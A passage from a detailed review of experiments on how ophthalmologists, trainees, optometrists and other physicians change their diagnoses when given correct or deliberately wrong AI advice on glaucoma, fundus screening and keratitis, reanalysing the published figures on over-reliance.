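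When trainees disagreed with the AI's first suggestion, they changed their answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% for experts. This does not establish that trainees rely on the AI too much, because their unaided accuracy was only 51.5%, and the AI was more likely to be right when they disagreed. With assistance, their accuracy rose to 75.5%, at the top of the 72–76% range across the four experience groups. Experts changed their answers less often, which would have kept some wrong answers as well as right ones. Separating these effects requires knowing how each group did when the AI was wrong, as in the glaucoma experiments with planted errors.

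Other assistants of this type have produced large gains, but without a published count of the AI errors that doctors adopted. *The rise of multimodal foundation models in medicine and ophthalmology* (Ashraf, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial from *An eyecare foundation model for clinical assistance* (Wu, Qian and colleagues), in which 16 ophthalmologists diagnosed 92.2% of patients correctly with AI and 75.4% without it. *Multimodal natural language processing in ophthalmology* cites a rise from 81.0% to 92.3% in primary care doctors' accuracy for referable retinopathy with another system, DeepDR-LLM. Neither account includes a count of adopted errors.

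### Four physicians from other specialties

Kim and Song (2025), in *AI-Augmented Fundus Disease Screening by Non-Ophthalmologist Physicians*, tested two endocrinologists, a rheumatologist and a surgeon, all with much less training in eye disease but some experience of screening fundus images. They read 500 photographs from a Korean health screening programme, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with the AI's labels, probabilities and heatmaps. Each photograph showed either a healthy eye or one or more of five conditions, including diabetic retinopathy and suspected glaucoma.

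Kim and Song declared no funding in their preprint, but Song is an inventor on a patent for the algorithm. They also set the reference standard without seeing the readers' answers.

The abstracts of both versions of the paper give accuracy as 82.8% unaided and 91.1% with AI, but the journal version's results section gives 43.9% and 64.7%. The higher pair seems to be an average of six yes-or-no judgements per image, one for each condition and one for "normal". Averaging each reader's six accuracies in the preprint gives the reported overall figures for three of the four readers and comes within about a percentage point for the fourth. Under this scoring, a doctor who calls an eye with suspected glaucoma "normal" gets two judgements wrong and four right, and scores 67% for that image.

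The choice of scale also affects the comparison with the AI. The preprint reports 84.5% for the AI, below the assisted doctors' 91.1%. But the AI errors it lists for the six labels add up to 196 in 3,000 judgements, which means 93.5% were correct. On the same scale, the AI alone did slightly better than the doctors who used it.

Kim and Song count 751 readings that improved with the AI and 189 that worsened. One doctor accounted for 83 of the worsened readings, and the others for between 32 and 38 each. These are changes between sessions six weeks apart, and Kim and Song do not report whether the AI was wrong on the images that worsened. The counts also don't match the accuracies in either the preprint or the journal version. For one reader, the net improvement is 201 images, or 40% of the set, but the reported gain is 11 points in the preprint and 21 in the journal. The scoring rule also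 hides some errors, because an image with a single disease counts as correct if the reader names that disease, even if they also name diseases it doesn't show.

The results for healthy eyes give some indication of how the doctors did when the AI was wrong. The published error counts and scores imply that only 43 of the 500 images were healthy and that the AI labelled just 4 of them normal. On average, the doctors recognised about 25 of the 43 unaided and about 20 with the AI, a fall of 12 percentage points. But this amounts to five images per doctor, and the four doctors differed from one another by more than that.

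The doctors also called diseased eyes normal much less often with the AI, 18 times per reader compared with 56 unaided. They seem to have grown warier of the label "normal" in general, and did not necessarily copy false diagnoses. The AI gave only 30 false disease labels in the whole set, so it named no disease for the doctors to copy on at least 9 of the 39 healthy eyes that it failed to label normal.

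## Trainees and experts grading glaucoma with planted AI errors

In all the studies described so far, the errors came from real AI systems. Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025) planted the errors in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*. They had 45 ophthalmologists grade glaucoma on fundus photographs using a "mimic AI" that gave the wrong grade 30% of the time. When shown its grades, trainees correctly graded 66.5% of the images it got right and 41.5% of those it got wrong.

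On images with wrong AI grades, the ophthalmologists as a group did about as well as they had in an earlier session without AI. So although the trainees' gap looks like heavy over-reliance, most of it probably reflects how much the AI's correct grades helped them. The results for healthy eyes may still hide a real loss.

### Glaucoma on a photograph

The optic disc is the pale, round area of the retina where nerve fibres leave the eye. It has a hollow in the middle, called the cup. Glaucoma destroys nerve fibres, so the rim of the disc gets thinner and the cup gets larger. Graders often estimate the cup-to-disc ratio, the height of the cup divided by the height of the disc.

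The ratio is an imperfect guide because some healthy eyes have large cups. HealthDay's *Machine learning outperforms human graders for diagnosing glaucoma* describes a study in which people estimated it from photographs. Their estimate would be larger for a right eye with definite or suspected glaucoma than for a right eye without it about 79% of the time. Specialists working only from photographs also miss many cases. In *Evaluation of an offline, artificial intelligence system for referable glaucoma screening*, they detected 67 of 111 true cases (60%) from images taken with a smartphone-based camera.

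Kashiwagi and colleagues' readers also had to judge how severe the glaucoma was, unlike optometrists deciding whether to refer a patient for suspected glaucoma. The reference standard for severity was a visual field test, which measures how well a patient sees faint lights in different parts of their vision. The result, in decibels (dB), shows how far the patient's average sensitivity falls below normal. Glaucoma was mild above −6 dB, moderate between −6 and −12, and severe below −12. Eyes at −5.9 and −6.1 dB therefore belong to different classes, though no photograph could show the difference.

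### Two readings, a week or more apart

The 120 photographs came from patients at a Japanese university hospital. Thirty showed healthy eyes, and 30 each showed mild, moderate and severe glaucoma. Readers had 30 seconds to grade each photograph. They first graded all 120 without AI. At least a week later, they graded the same photographs in a new random order, with the mimic AI's grade on screen.

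The researchers recruited 26 experts and 23 trainees. The experts had finished specialist training and had at least five years of clinical experience, and the trainees were in their first two years of that training. The researchers excluded four readers for breaking the protocol. They do not state the final size of each group, but the questionnaire percentages suggest that nearly all the excluded readers were trainees.

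They planted the errors according to fixed rules:

| True class | Wrong grade shown |
|---|---|
| Healthy | Mild, for 30% of images |
| Mild | Healthy, for 15%; moderate, for 15% |
| Moderate | Mild, for 15%; severe, for 15% |
| Severe | Moderate, for 30% |

This gives 9 AI-wrong images in each class and 36 in total. Every planted error is a single step away from the right grade, so none of them is absurd. (Fifteen per cent of 30 is 4.5, so the actual numbers in the middle classes must have been slightly uneven.)

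The rules limit what the results can show about different kinds of error. On a healthy eye, both the AI and the reader can only be wrong by reporting disease, so every error is a false positive. The published scores for the mild and moderate classes combine grades that were too high with grades that were too low.

The results for missed glaucoma cannot be isolated. The mimic AI missed glaucoma only when it showed a mild eye as healthy, which happened on four or five images, and Kashiwagi and colleagues report those together with the mild eyes shown as moderate. All the errors on severe eyes were grades that were too low, but a severe eye shown as moderate still has a diagnosis of glaucoma. In nearly two thirds of the planted errors, the AI correctly reported glaucoma and got only the severity wrong.

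### The gap between right and wrong AI grades

Overall accuracy rose from 48.4% in the first trial to 59.6% in the second (*P* < 0.001). Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct grades in the second trial.

| | Trainees, AI right | Trainees, AI wrong | Experts, AI right | Experts, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 84.6% | 51.5% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
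| Mild | 55.6% | 37.3% | 49.0% | 42.1% |
| Moderate | 55.3% | 39.9% | 43.8% | 36.2% |
| Severe | 70.5% | 37.7% | 66.8% | 51.5% |
| All | 66.5% | 41.5% | 62.3% | 52.7% |

The right–wrong gap was 25 points for trainees and about 10 for experts. The trainees' gap was significant in every class. The paper's text calls the experts' differences not significant, which is true of each class separately, but its table gives *P* = 0.017 for all classes together.

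The paper also reports a "rate of improvement" of 24.9% for trainees and 9.7% for experts on images with correct responses. These figures are almost identical to the right–wrong gaps, so they probably compare images the AI got right with images it got wrong in the second trial, and should not be read as improvements over unaided grading.

On healthy eyes, trainees wrongly reported glaucoma about 15% of the time when the AI called the eye healthy and 49% when it raised a false alarm. For experts, the figures were about 10% and 19%, and the difference was not significant. Trainees seem to have been much more willing than experts to accept a false alarm, but the paper gives no unaided scores for the same nine eyes.

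### How a large gap can exist without a loss

Kashiwagi and colleagues compared accuracy on the AI-wrong images with accuracy in the first trial and found no significant difference for all evaluators together. The published figures show how this is possible. Across both groups, second-trial accuracy was 63.9% on AI-right images and 47.9% on AI-wrong images, a gap of 16 points. In the first trial, accuracy on all images was 48.4%. If the AI-wrong images were as difficult as the rest, then:

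- the gain on AI-right images was 63.9 − 48.4 = 15.5 points
- the loss on AI-wrong images was 48.4 − 47.9 = 0.5 points

Almost the entire gap would then come from the AI's correct grades helping readers. They did much better when the AI was right and about the same as before when it was wrong.

Equal difficulty is a more reasonable assumption here than in studies of natural errors, because the researchers decided where the errors went and put the same number in each class. But they do not explain how they chose the images within a class. Let *D* be the unaided accuracy on AI-right images minus the unaided accuracy on AI-wrong images, in percentage points. Unaided accuracy on the AI-wrong images is then 48.4 − 0.7 × *D*, so

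Loss = 0.5 − 0.7 × *D*

If the images where the AI was wrong were 10 points easier than the others, *D* is −10 and the loss is 7.5 points. If they were 10 points harder, readers improved by 6.5 points on them.

The paper's comparison may avoid this problem, but it is not clear which first-trial images it used. If it used the same 36 images, it measures the change directly. If it used all 120, it essentially compares 48.4% with 47.9% and depends on the same assumption about difficulty.

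In several experiments outside eye care, people answered once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. Liu's reanalysis of these experiments, *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), shows that similar scores on cases the AI got wrong can hide very different losses.

| Task | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements about art | 51.2% | 34.0% | 17.2 points |
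| Skin diagnosis by professionals | 51.0% | 43.9% | 7.1 points |
| Trip planning | 47.3% | 45.7% | 1.6 points |

The skin diagnoses seem to come from *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which reports the same 7-point fall among dermatologists. The trip planners were wrong on more than half of the cases with bad advice, but they had made nearly all of those errors before seeing the advice. Their final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% depending on the version of the task, and Liu found that this mostly reflected differences in their first answers.

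### Separating trainees from experts

Kashiwagi and colleagues do not report the comparison with the first trial separately for trainees and experts. This matters because trainees are usually less accurate than experts without AI. In *Development of an Algorithm to Assist in the Diagnosis*, which used photographs of eyes with a blocked retinal vein, specialists detected 80% of glaucoma cases unaided and residents 46%. Trainees would therefore have made some of their errors on images the AI got wrong even without its help.

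The published figures do allow an estimate of each group's baseline. In the second trial, the AI was right on 70% of images, so the trainees' overall accuracy was

0.7 × 66.5 + 0.3 × 41.5 = 59.0%

With the AI's help, the trainees improved by 14.2 points, from a calculated accuracy of 44.8% in the first trial to 59.0% in the second. The experts improved by 8.6 points, from a calculated 50.8% to 59.4%. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 6.0 points to 0.4.

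Assuming again that the AI-wrong images were of average difficulty, the gaps divide as follows:

| | Trainees | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy, all images | 44.8% | 50.8% |
| Gain on AI-right images | 21.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Loss on AI-wrong images | 3.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Right–wrong gap | 25.0 points | 9.6 points |

The experts' negative loss means they did slightly better than before. The trainees' gap was about 15 points larger than the experts', and about two thirds of this difference comes from their larger gain. These estimates support the paper's conclusion that the AI influenced trainees more strongly, but most of the additional influence seems to have been helpful.

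### A possible loss on healthy eyes

The average loss may be small because a loss on healthy eyes cancelled out an improvement on diseased ones. Accuracy on healthy eyes was the only result that did not improve significantly in either group. In the second trial, it was about 75% for trainees and 87% for experts, counting AI-right and AI-wrong images together. If it was the same in the first trial, and the nine eyes with false alarms were typical, the trainees' accuracy on those nine fell from about 75% to 51.5%. That is a loss of about 23 points, or roughly two of the nine eyes. The experts' loss would be about 6 points.

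These estimates are rough because a non-significant change between trials can still be real. If the trainees had improved by 5 points on healthy eyes overall, their loss on the false alarms would be about 18 points. Still, the estimates suggest that trainees adopted some false positives they would have avoided alone. The first-trial scores for those nine eyes would be enough to check this.

If the estimates for healthy eyes are right, both groups must have improved by about 4 points on diseased eyes that the AI graded wrongly. These wrong grades could have helped because most of them still correctly indicated glaucoma. For example, if a reader would have called an eye with mild glaucoma healthy and the AI calls it moderate, a reader who compromises between the two will correctly answer "mild". Seeing the AI's grades on many other eyes could also teach readers roughly where the boundaries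 between the classes lie.

### What practice could hide

The improvement might also have come from practice, since every reader did the unaided trial first. Kashiwagi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

Practice would make the AI look more helpful and less harmful than it was. Suppose a second unaided reading would have raised accuracy by 5 points, to 53.4%, making that the fair baseline for the second trial. Against that baseline, the gain on images the AI graded correctly would shrink from 15.5 points to 10.5, and the loss on images it graded incorrectly would grow from 0.5 points to 5.5. The gap between the two groups of images would still be 16 points, so it can't be used to detect a practice effect.

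A control group that graded the photographs twice without AI would have settled the matter. It would also have let researchers estimate how often readers took the AI's advice in each case, using a method described in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). The method compares the share of the control group that disagrees with the AI with the share among people who saw its advice, and the proportional drop is the estimate. In an invented example, the AI reports glaucoma in a healthy eye, and 80% of the control group but only 60% of the assisted readers call the eye healthy. The advice then changed the answers of 20 out of every 80 readers it could have misled, or a quarter. Another solution is to measure unaided accuracy on the images with planted errors and report it for each group of readers, as *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis* does.

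### Reading times and the questionnaire

Readers took 10.8 seconds per image in the first trial and 9.0 in the second. Trainees sped up more, from 11.4 seconds to 8.4, while experts went from 10.4 to 9.4. (The paper prints the trainees' two times in reverse order but describes the second trial as faster.) Kashiwagi and colleagues see the trainees' shorter times as a further sign that they relied on the AI. The speedup is some evidence of reliance, since without AI the trainees had been slower than the experts, but the trainees may also have gained more from practice.

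Readers took 9.3 seconds when the AI was wrong and 8.5 seconds when it was right (*P* = 0.001), which suggests that they often noticed that the grade conflicted with the photograph and hesitated. The paper also reports that experts slowed down by 1.64 seconds and trainees by 1.32. Those two figures can't both be right if the overall difference was only 0.8 seconds, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In Djoumessi and colleagues' study, ophthalmologists did not slow down on images the AI got wrong.

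After the second trial, readers rated how much the AI had influenced their answers. In the printed table, experts appear to have felt more influenced than trainees, but the text says the opposite. The labels in the table's first row seem to be swapped. Its "expert" percentages (0, 16.7, 55.6 and 27.8) give whole numbers of people in a group of 18, and its "trainee" percentages fit a group of 26. In the other two rows, the experts' answers fit 26 people and the trainees' fit 18 or come close. With the first-row labels corrected, 15 of 18 trainees and 18 of 26 experts reported a mild or strong influence. The text describes the difference between the groups as non-significant.

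### Telling readers that the AI is accurate

Kashiwagi and colleagues told the readers that the system could judge both the presence and the severity of glaucoma very accurately, but it gave them a wrong grade on almost a third of the images. The readers would have had trouble noticing the errors in severity, because their own severity grades were often wrong. The message may have made them more willing to follow the AI, but every reader received it, so the study cannot measure its effect.

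Experiments on other tasks have varied what people are told about an AI. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by their main colour. The AI was consistently wrong about one type of sample. Students misclassified 13% of those samples if they had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% were correct, and 29% if they had read nothing about its accuracy. Only the difference between the first and last groups was clearly significant, and only in the second half of the assisted task. The groups did about equally well on the samples the AI classified correctly.

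Mentioning the errors therefore seems to make people more careful. The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of praise, since "80% correct" also implies that one answer in five is wrong. The message in the glaucoma study contained no such warning.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, came closer to testing the effect of praise. Their 94 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI whose accuracy was given as 95%, 70% or unknown. The AI was the same under every label and was right about 93% of the time. When it was wrong, participants' odds of answering correctly were about 1.4 times as high with the 70% label as with the 95% label. This would fit the idea that a claim of high accuracy encourages over-reliance, but the difference was not significant (*P* = 0.19),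 and the AI was wrong on only 14 pairs of faces.

General messages about AI had no significant effect on radiologists' errors in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly assigned some of the 92 radiologists to watch a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, or to watch no video, before they read mammograms with planted AI errors. Across the whole study, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong.

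A run of correct answers may persuade readers more than a statement does. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The AI's suggestions were correct on the first 10, to establish its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers were right on 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were right on 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures again compare accuracy under correct and incorrect suggestions. The account does not mention a group that began without the 10 correct suggestions, so it is unclear how much the early successes contributed.

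## Optometrists deciding glaucoma referrals with and without AI explanations

The readers in Kashiwagi and colleagues' study saw only the AI's grade. An explanation might help a reader notice that the AI's output is wrong, or might make the output more convincing. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an online study of 87 optometrists, who judged how soon patients should see a glaucoma specialist. The AI models used routine eye-care data to predict whether a patient would need glaucoma surgery, rather than detecting glaucoma in photographs, and the researchers turned each prediction into referral advice.

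The optometrists agreed with wrong advice 77% of the time when it came without an explanation, and 92% when it came with a list of the measurements that had most influenced the model. But the study included only four wrong recommendations, and some may have been reasonable.

### Test results instead of photographs

For each patient, the optometrists saw age, gender, race, visual acuity, eye pressure, eye medications and the results of two tests. The visual field report gave the average loss of sensitivity (the "mean deviation"), a measure of how uneven the loss was (the "pattern standard deviation"), and plots of where it was. The OCT report gave the cup-to-disc ratio and the thickness of the retinal nerve fibre layer, which glaucoma thins, with diagrams of the thickness around the optic disc.

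The list of materials includes no fundus photographs or OCT cross-sections, so the optometrists worked from measurements that a machine had extracted from images. The study tests how people combine AI advice with test results, and its findings may not apply to reading the images themselves.

The optometrists chose between referral within 3 months, referral within 3 to 12 months, and no referral at present. They had a median of nine years' experience, and about half had completed an optometry residency.

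### Two models and two kinds of explanation

One model was a deep-learning network based on earlier work that Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2024) describe in *Deep learning-based identification of eyes at risk for glaucoma surgery*. The network arranges the visual field and nerve fibre measurements in 12 × 12 grids and processes them like an image. It then combines the result with eye pressure, age and other data to give a probability of surgery.

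Nobody can follow such a network's calculation directly, so any explanation has to come from a separate analysis of the finished model. This is called a *post hoc* explanation, and Google's retinopathy heatmaps were another example. Gomez and colleagues used a method called SHAP, which takes the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the patient, and divides it among the measurements. For one eye in Wang and colleagues' study, the average was 0.40 and the prediction was 0.63, so the contributions added up to 0.23.

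The optometrists saw only the names of the three most important measurements, not how much each had contributed. In the published example, the advice was to refer within 3 months, and the reasons were high pattern standard deviation, a thin nerve fibre layer and low mean deviation.

The other model was a scorecard, like those that lenders use to rate borrowers. It has an *intrinsic* explanation, because the calculation is simple enough to show in full. Every patient starts at 470 points, and each measurement changes the score. Below 395, the advice is referral within 3 months. Between 395 and 500 it is referral within 3 to 12 months, and above 500 it is no referral. The published example, also an urgent referral, works out as

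470 − 9 − 55 − 19 − 28 − 17 = 342

A reader can check this and rework it. If the measurement behind the 55-point deduction looked unreliable, leaving out that deduction would give 397 and change the advice to referral within 3 to 12 months. With the SHAP list, an optometrist who distrusted one of the three measurements could not tell whether the advice depended on it.

### Twenty patients, five for each display

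The cases came from patient records at the Wilmer Eye Institute, a specialist centre in Baltimore. The reference standard was each patient's actual outcome: surgery within 3 months, surgery within 3 to 12 months, or no surgery within a year. The researchers chose 20 cases in which both models gave the same recommendation, so that only the explanation differed between displays.

The models were right on 16 of the 20 cases and made natural errors on the other four. In three, they advised urgent referral for an eye that had no surgery within a year. In the fourth, they advised no referral for an eye that had surgery within 3 months.

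Each optometrist judged all 20 cases, five in each of four conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, the recommendation with three features, and the recommendation with the scorecard. The researchers assigned the cases at random, with one case the AI got wrong in each set of five. The unaided set always came first, and the order of the other three varied.

Different people therefore saw the same cases with different displays, which makes the explanations easy to compare. But practice may have improved the assisted answers, because they always came after the unaided ones.

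The study included three false alarms and one miss, which Gomez and colleagues say they chose to mirror the network's performance. In their tests on other patients, however, the network wrongly cleared about 14 eyes for every 10 it wrongly flagged for surgery, while the scorecard wrongly cleared only 2 or 3 for every 10. The study's mix therefore resembles the scorecard's errors more than the network's, and its results are mostly about false alarms.

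### Accuracy with and without the AI

The optometrists were right on 50.8% of cases unaided and 59.9% with AI, a gain of a little under half a case per set of five. Accuracy was significantly higher with each of the three AI displays than without AI, but it did not differ significantly between the displays.

The AI alone scored 80% because the researchers chose the cases to give that figure. On the separate test set, the network scored 77% and the scorecard 71%. Going by the published figures, about three quarters of the test eyes had no surgery within a year, so answering "no referral" every time would have been about as accurate as the network. The network identified only 35% of the eyes that had surgery within 3 months, and the scorecard 69%. Each identified about a quarter of the eyes that had surgery within 3 to 12 months, but the AI was right on all four such eyes that the researchers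 selected for the optometrists' study. The finding that optometrists with AI do worse than the AI alone therefore applies to a selection of cases that favoured the AI.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Gomez and colleagues report how often the optometrists agreed with the AI overall and when it was wrong, so their agreement when it was right can be calculated. With the recommendation alone, for example, they agreed with the AI in 72% of all cases and 77% of those it got wrong, which means they agreed in (5 × 72% − 77%) / 4, or about 71%, of those it got right.

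| | Recommendation alone | With three features | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all cases | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement, all cases | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| Agreement, AI right (calculated) | 71% | 75% | 77% |
| Agreement, AI wrong | 77% (67 of 87) | 92% (80 of 87) | 85% (74 of 87) |

The differences in overall agreement were just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.053). On the cases the AI got wrong, agreement differed significantly among the three displays (*P* = 0.006). In pairwise comparisons, agreement was higher with the three features than with the recommendation alone (*P* = 0.02), and the scorecard did not differ significantly from either.

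The optometrists agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because most of the wrong advice was to refer urgently, which they tended to do anyway. Working unaided, they overstated the urgency in 49% of the cases where that was possible, so many would presumably have made the same choice without the AI. Each optometrist judged one of the cases the AI got wrong without seeing its advice, but the preprint gives no separate score for these answers, so the effect of the wrong advice on accuracy is unknown.

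Optometrists who rejected the AI's wrong advice did not necessarily choose the correct answer, which was always at the opposite end of the scale. The published averages suggest that at most about one optometrist in ten chose it with any of the displays. Most of those who disagreed with the AI seem to have chosen the middle option.

### Did the explanations make wrong advice more convincing?

The comparison between displays is more informative than the agreement rates. Random assignment should make the AI-wrong cases about equally difficult in each condition, so shared errors cannot easily explain why 13 more optometrists accepted the wrong advice when it included three features. The features raised agreement by about 15 points when the AI was wrong, but by only about 4 when it was right.

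One plausible explanation is that the listed features were accurate. A patient whom the model wrongly flags for surgery may well have an uneven visual field and a thin nerve fibre layer. An optometrist who sees these findings listed and confirms them in the test results may conclude that the advice is right. The list does not include other measurements that might point the other way.

However, the 261 assisted answers to wrong advice concern only four patients. The percentages could shift simply because more optometrists happened to see the one missed case under one display than another. Gomez and colleagues call the effect small and advise caution, since each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per display. The result also does not establish that post hoc explanations are worse than intrinsic ones, because the difference between 80 and 74 optometrists could easily be chance.

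Just over half of the optometrists preferred the scorecard explanation and 31% preferred the three-feature explanation. Only 2% preferred the recommendation alone, the display with which they most often rejected wrong advice. Their ratings of trust in the AI hardly differed between displays. They took longer with either kind of explanation (a median of 33 seconds per case, compared with 28 without one), so their greater agreement with explained advice did not come from rushing.

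Evidence from other areas of medicine is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists reading chest X-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's answer alone.

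*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes closer to separating errors caused by AI advice from those physicians would have made anyway, because it compares their assisted answers with their unaided ones. Physicians who were right unaided resisted wrong advice from a language model 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Those who were wrong unaided adopted correct advice 77% of the time with a supporting citation, compared with 34% without one. The physicians judged whether a citation supported the advice, so the wrong advice in the "supported" group may also have been more plausible in other ways.

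### From the preprint to the journal

The published version, *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (2025), has a more cautious title and conclusion. Gomez, Wang and colleagues write that explanations did not improve performance and left optometrists uncertain about when to trust the AI. "Knowledge imbalance" means that optometrists know their patients and the setting, while the AI has learned from specialist data and relies on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. The researchers had hoped explanations would let optometrists check the AI's advice against what they knew.

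The cautious conclusion fits the preprint's results better than the preprint's title does. AI advice improved accuracy, but explaining the advice brought no significant further gain. The journal version seems to differ mainly in its interpretation. Its abstract reports the same 87 participants and rounded accuracies (51% unaided, 60% assisted and 80% for the AI), and mentions no new experiment or reanalysis. The over-reliance finding was already in the preprint, though not in the preprint's abstract.

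The journal abstract also reports that both kinds of explanation contributed to "anchoring bias". In the preprint, Gomez and colleagues measured this as the number of steps between each answer and the AI's advice. The average was 0.33 steps with the recommendation alone, 0.24 with the three features (*P* = 0.030) and 0.22 with the scorecard (*P* = 0.013). "Bias" is a strong word, because the advice was right in four cases out of five, so staying close to it usually meant being right. They acknowledge in the preprint that anchoring to accurate advice can help.

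### Is an eye without surgery an eye that needs no referral?

One advantage of surgery as a reference standard is that it is a definite event with a date in the patient's records. But it doesn't measure whether a patient needed to see a specialist, because many patients with glaucoma need drops, laser treatment or close monitoring and never have an operation.

Referral guidelines are based on what the optometrist finds. LOCSU's *Glaucoma Pathway diagram* (2025), a guide for optometrists in the UK, calls for urgent referral if eye pressure is above 35 mmHg and emergency referral at 40 or more. In Western Australia, WA Health's *Glaucoma (chronic open angle glaucoma)* calls for patients with a pressure above 35 to be seen within seven days. Suppose a patient arrives with a pressure of 38, and a specialist lowers it with drops. By the study's standard, this patient needed no referral, so an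 AI that advised an urgent one would be wrong and an optometrist who agreed with it would count as over-reliant.

How the researchers selected patients makes this problem more serious. The non-surgical patients all had a second ophthalmology visit within a year of the first, and a further follow-up visit. They were already under a specialist centre's care, yet the "correct" answer was that they did not currently need a specialist. The answer options mentioned referral, not surgery, so an optometrist who followed ordinary guidelines could easily have scored badly. This may partly explain why unaided optometrists so often "overstated" the urgency.

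Whether a patient has surgery also depends on the surgeon and the patient. Wang and colleagues counted only the four operations most commonly used for uncontrolled glaucoma at their centre. They note that some patients refuse surgery, and that surgeons may delay in less clear cases because these operations often fail and sometimes cause severe loss of vision. In the survey *Young glaucoma specialist practice patterns*, the specialists who performed many trabeculectomies, one of the four operations, had performed more of them in training.

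Unequal access to treatment could also affect the network's predictions. *Racial and Gender Disparities for Glaucoma Treatment Rates in Upstate New York* cites studies in which Black patients in the US Medicare programme had fewer glaucoma operations than expected, and another in which they had higher odds of surgery than white patients. Race was one of the network's inputs. If some patients needed surgery and did not get it, the network could learn to predict the undertreatment, and those predictions would be correct by the reference standard.

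The three features made optometrists more likely to follow the same advice whether or not it was good, so the difference between the displays remains despite these doubts. But the doubts affect whether following the advice was a mistake. Three of the four wrong recommendations were urgent referrals for eyes that had no surgery, and some of those patients may have benefited from seeing a specialist soon. The fourth is more clearly wrong, because the AI advised no referral for a patient who had surgery within 3 months. The preprint combines the results for all four, so it is unclear whether the explanation also made optometrists more willing to leave that patient without a referral.

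## Corneal specialists, other ophthalmologists and residents misled on keratitis

*The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, by Hiroki Maehara's group in Japan, reports how each group of readers did without AI on the images for which the AI later gave a wrong answer. The glaucoma study with planted errors did not report this for trainees and experts. In the Japanese study, 23 ophthalmologists judged whether the inflammation in 60 photographs of corneas came from an infection or an immune reaction. They answered first unaided and then with an AI system whose output the researchers had falsified on 18 images. On those 18, accuracy fell from 56.3% to 38.2%.

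Most of the loss came from doctors who did not specialise in the cornea. The corneal specialists lost about 7 points. They probably lost less than the others, but seven people are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that the AI had not misled them.

### Why the cause of keratitis matters

Keratitis is inflammation of the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. In infectious keratitis, microbes invade the cornea. The study included infections by bacteria, fungi and *Acanthamoeba*, a single-celled organism. In immunological keratitis, the patient's own immune system does the damage. The study included three forms, which the review *Peripheral Ulcerative Keratitis* describes:

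- Peripheral ulcerative keratitis is a crescent-shaped ulcer near the edge of the cornea. Nearly half of patients also have an autoimmune disease such as rheumatoid arthritis.
- Marginal keratitis is a reaction to bacteria on the eyelids, and typically leaves a clear strip between the ulcer and the edge of the cornea.
- Phlyctenular keratitis begins as small nodules at the edge, with no clear strip.

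Oshika (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Ophthalmology*, calls the choice between infectious and noninfectious disease one of the most important in corneal diagnosis, because it decides whether the patient gets antibiotics or steroids. Steroids reduce inflammation but weaken the local defence against microbes. Hoffman, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Managing microbial keratitis in resource-limited settings*, advise doctors never to prescribe steroids for fungal or *Acanthamoeba* infections. In severe bacterial keratitis, doctors may consider them only if the patient has had at least 48 hours of intensive antibiotics and the eye is improving.

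Steroids can also hide an infection. *Acanthamoeba Keratitis Management and Prognostic Factors* cites a study of 109 eyes in which diagnosis took an average of 62 days if the patient had already used steroids and 23 days if not. In a Korean study cited in *The Impact of Corticosteroids on the Outcome of Fungal Disease*, patients with fungal keratitis needed surgery more often if they had received steroid drops (odds ratio 2.99). Neither study assigned treatment at random, so the eyes that received steroids may have differed in other ways. A large randomised trial in bacterial keratitis found little harm from steroids. But *Clinical comparative analysis of culture-proven bacterial keratitis* points out that patients in such trials had antibiotics first, so the results do not cover steroids given because a doctor mistook an infection for something else.

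The opposite mistake can be serious too. A separate review also titled *Peripheral Ulcerative Keratitis* (Guerrero-Acosta, Ortiz-Morales and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cornea perforates in roughly 11% to 23% of patients with the disease, and that the disease can be the first sign of a life-threatening inflammation of the blood vessels. A doctor who treats it only as an infection delays the drugs the patient needs. Mistaking marginal keratitis for an infection probably does less harm, since its usual treatment already includes antibiotic drops.

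### Readers, photographs and false outputs

The readers were seven corneal specialists (with an average of 14.7 years in ophthalmology), seven other board-certified ophthalmologists (7.4 years) and nine residents (2.9 years). Of the other board-certified ophthalmologists, two specialised in glaucoma, two in eye tumours and two in cataract, and one had no specialty. A trade report by Moroz, *Study highlights risks of AI misguidance in ophthalmology*, gives the total as 46, but the 7 specialists and 16 non-specialists it lists add up to the correct total of 23.

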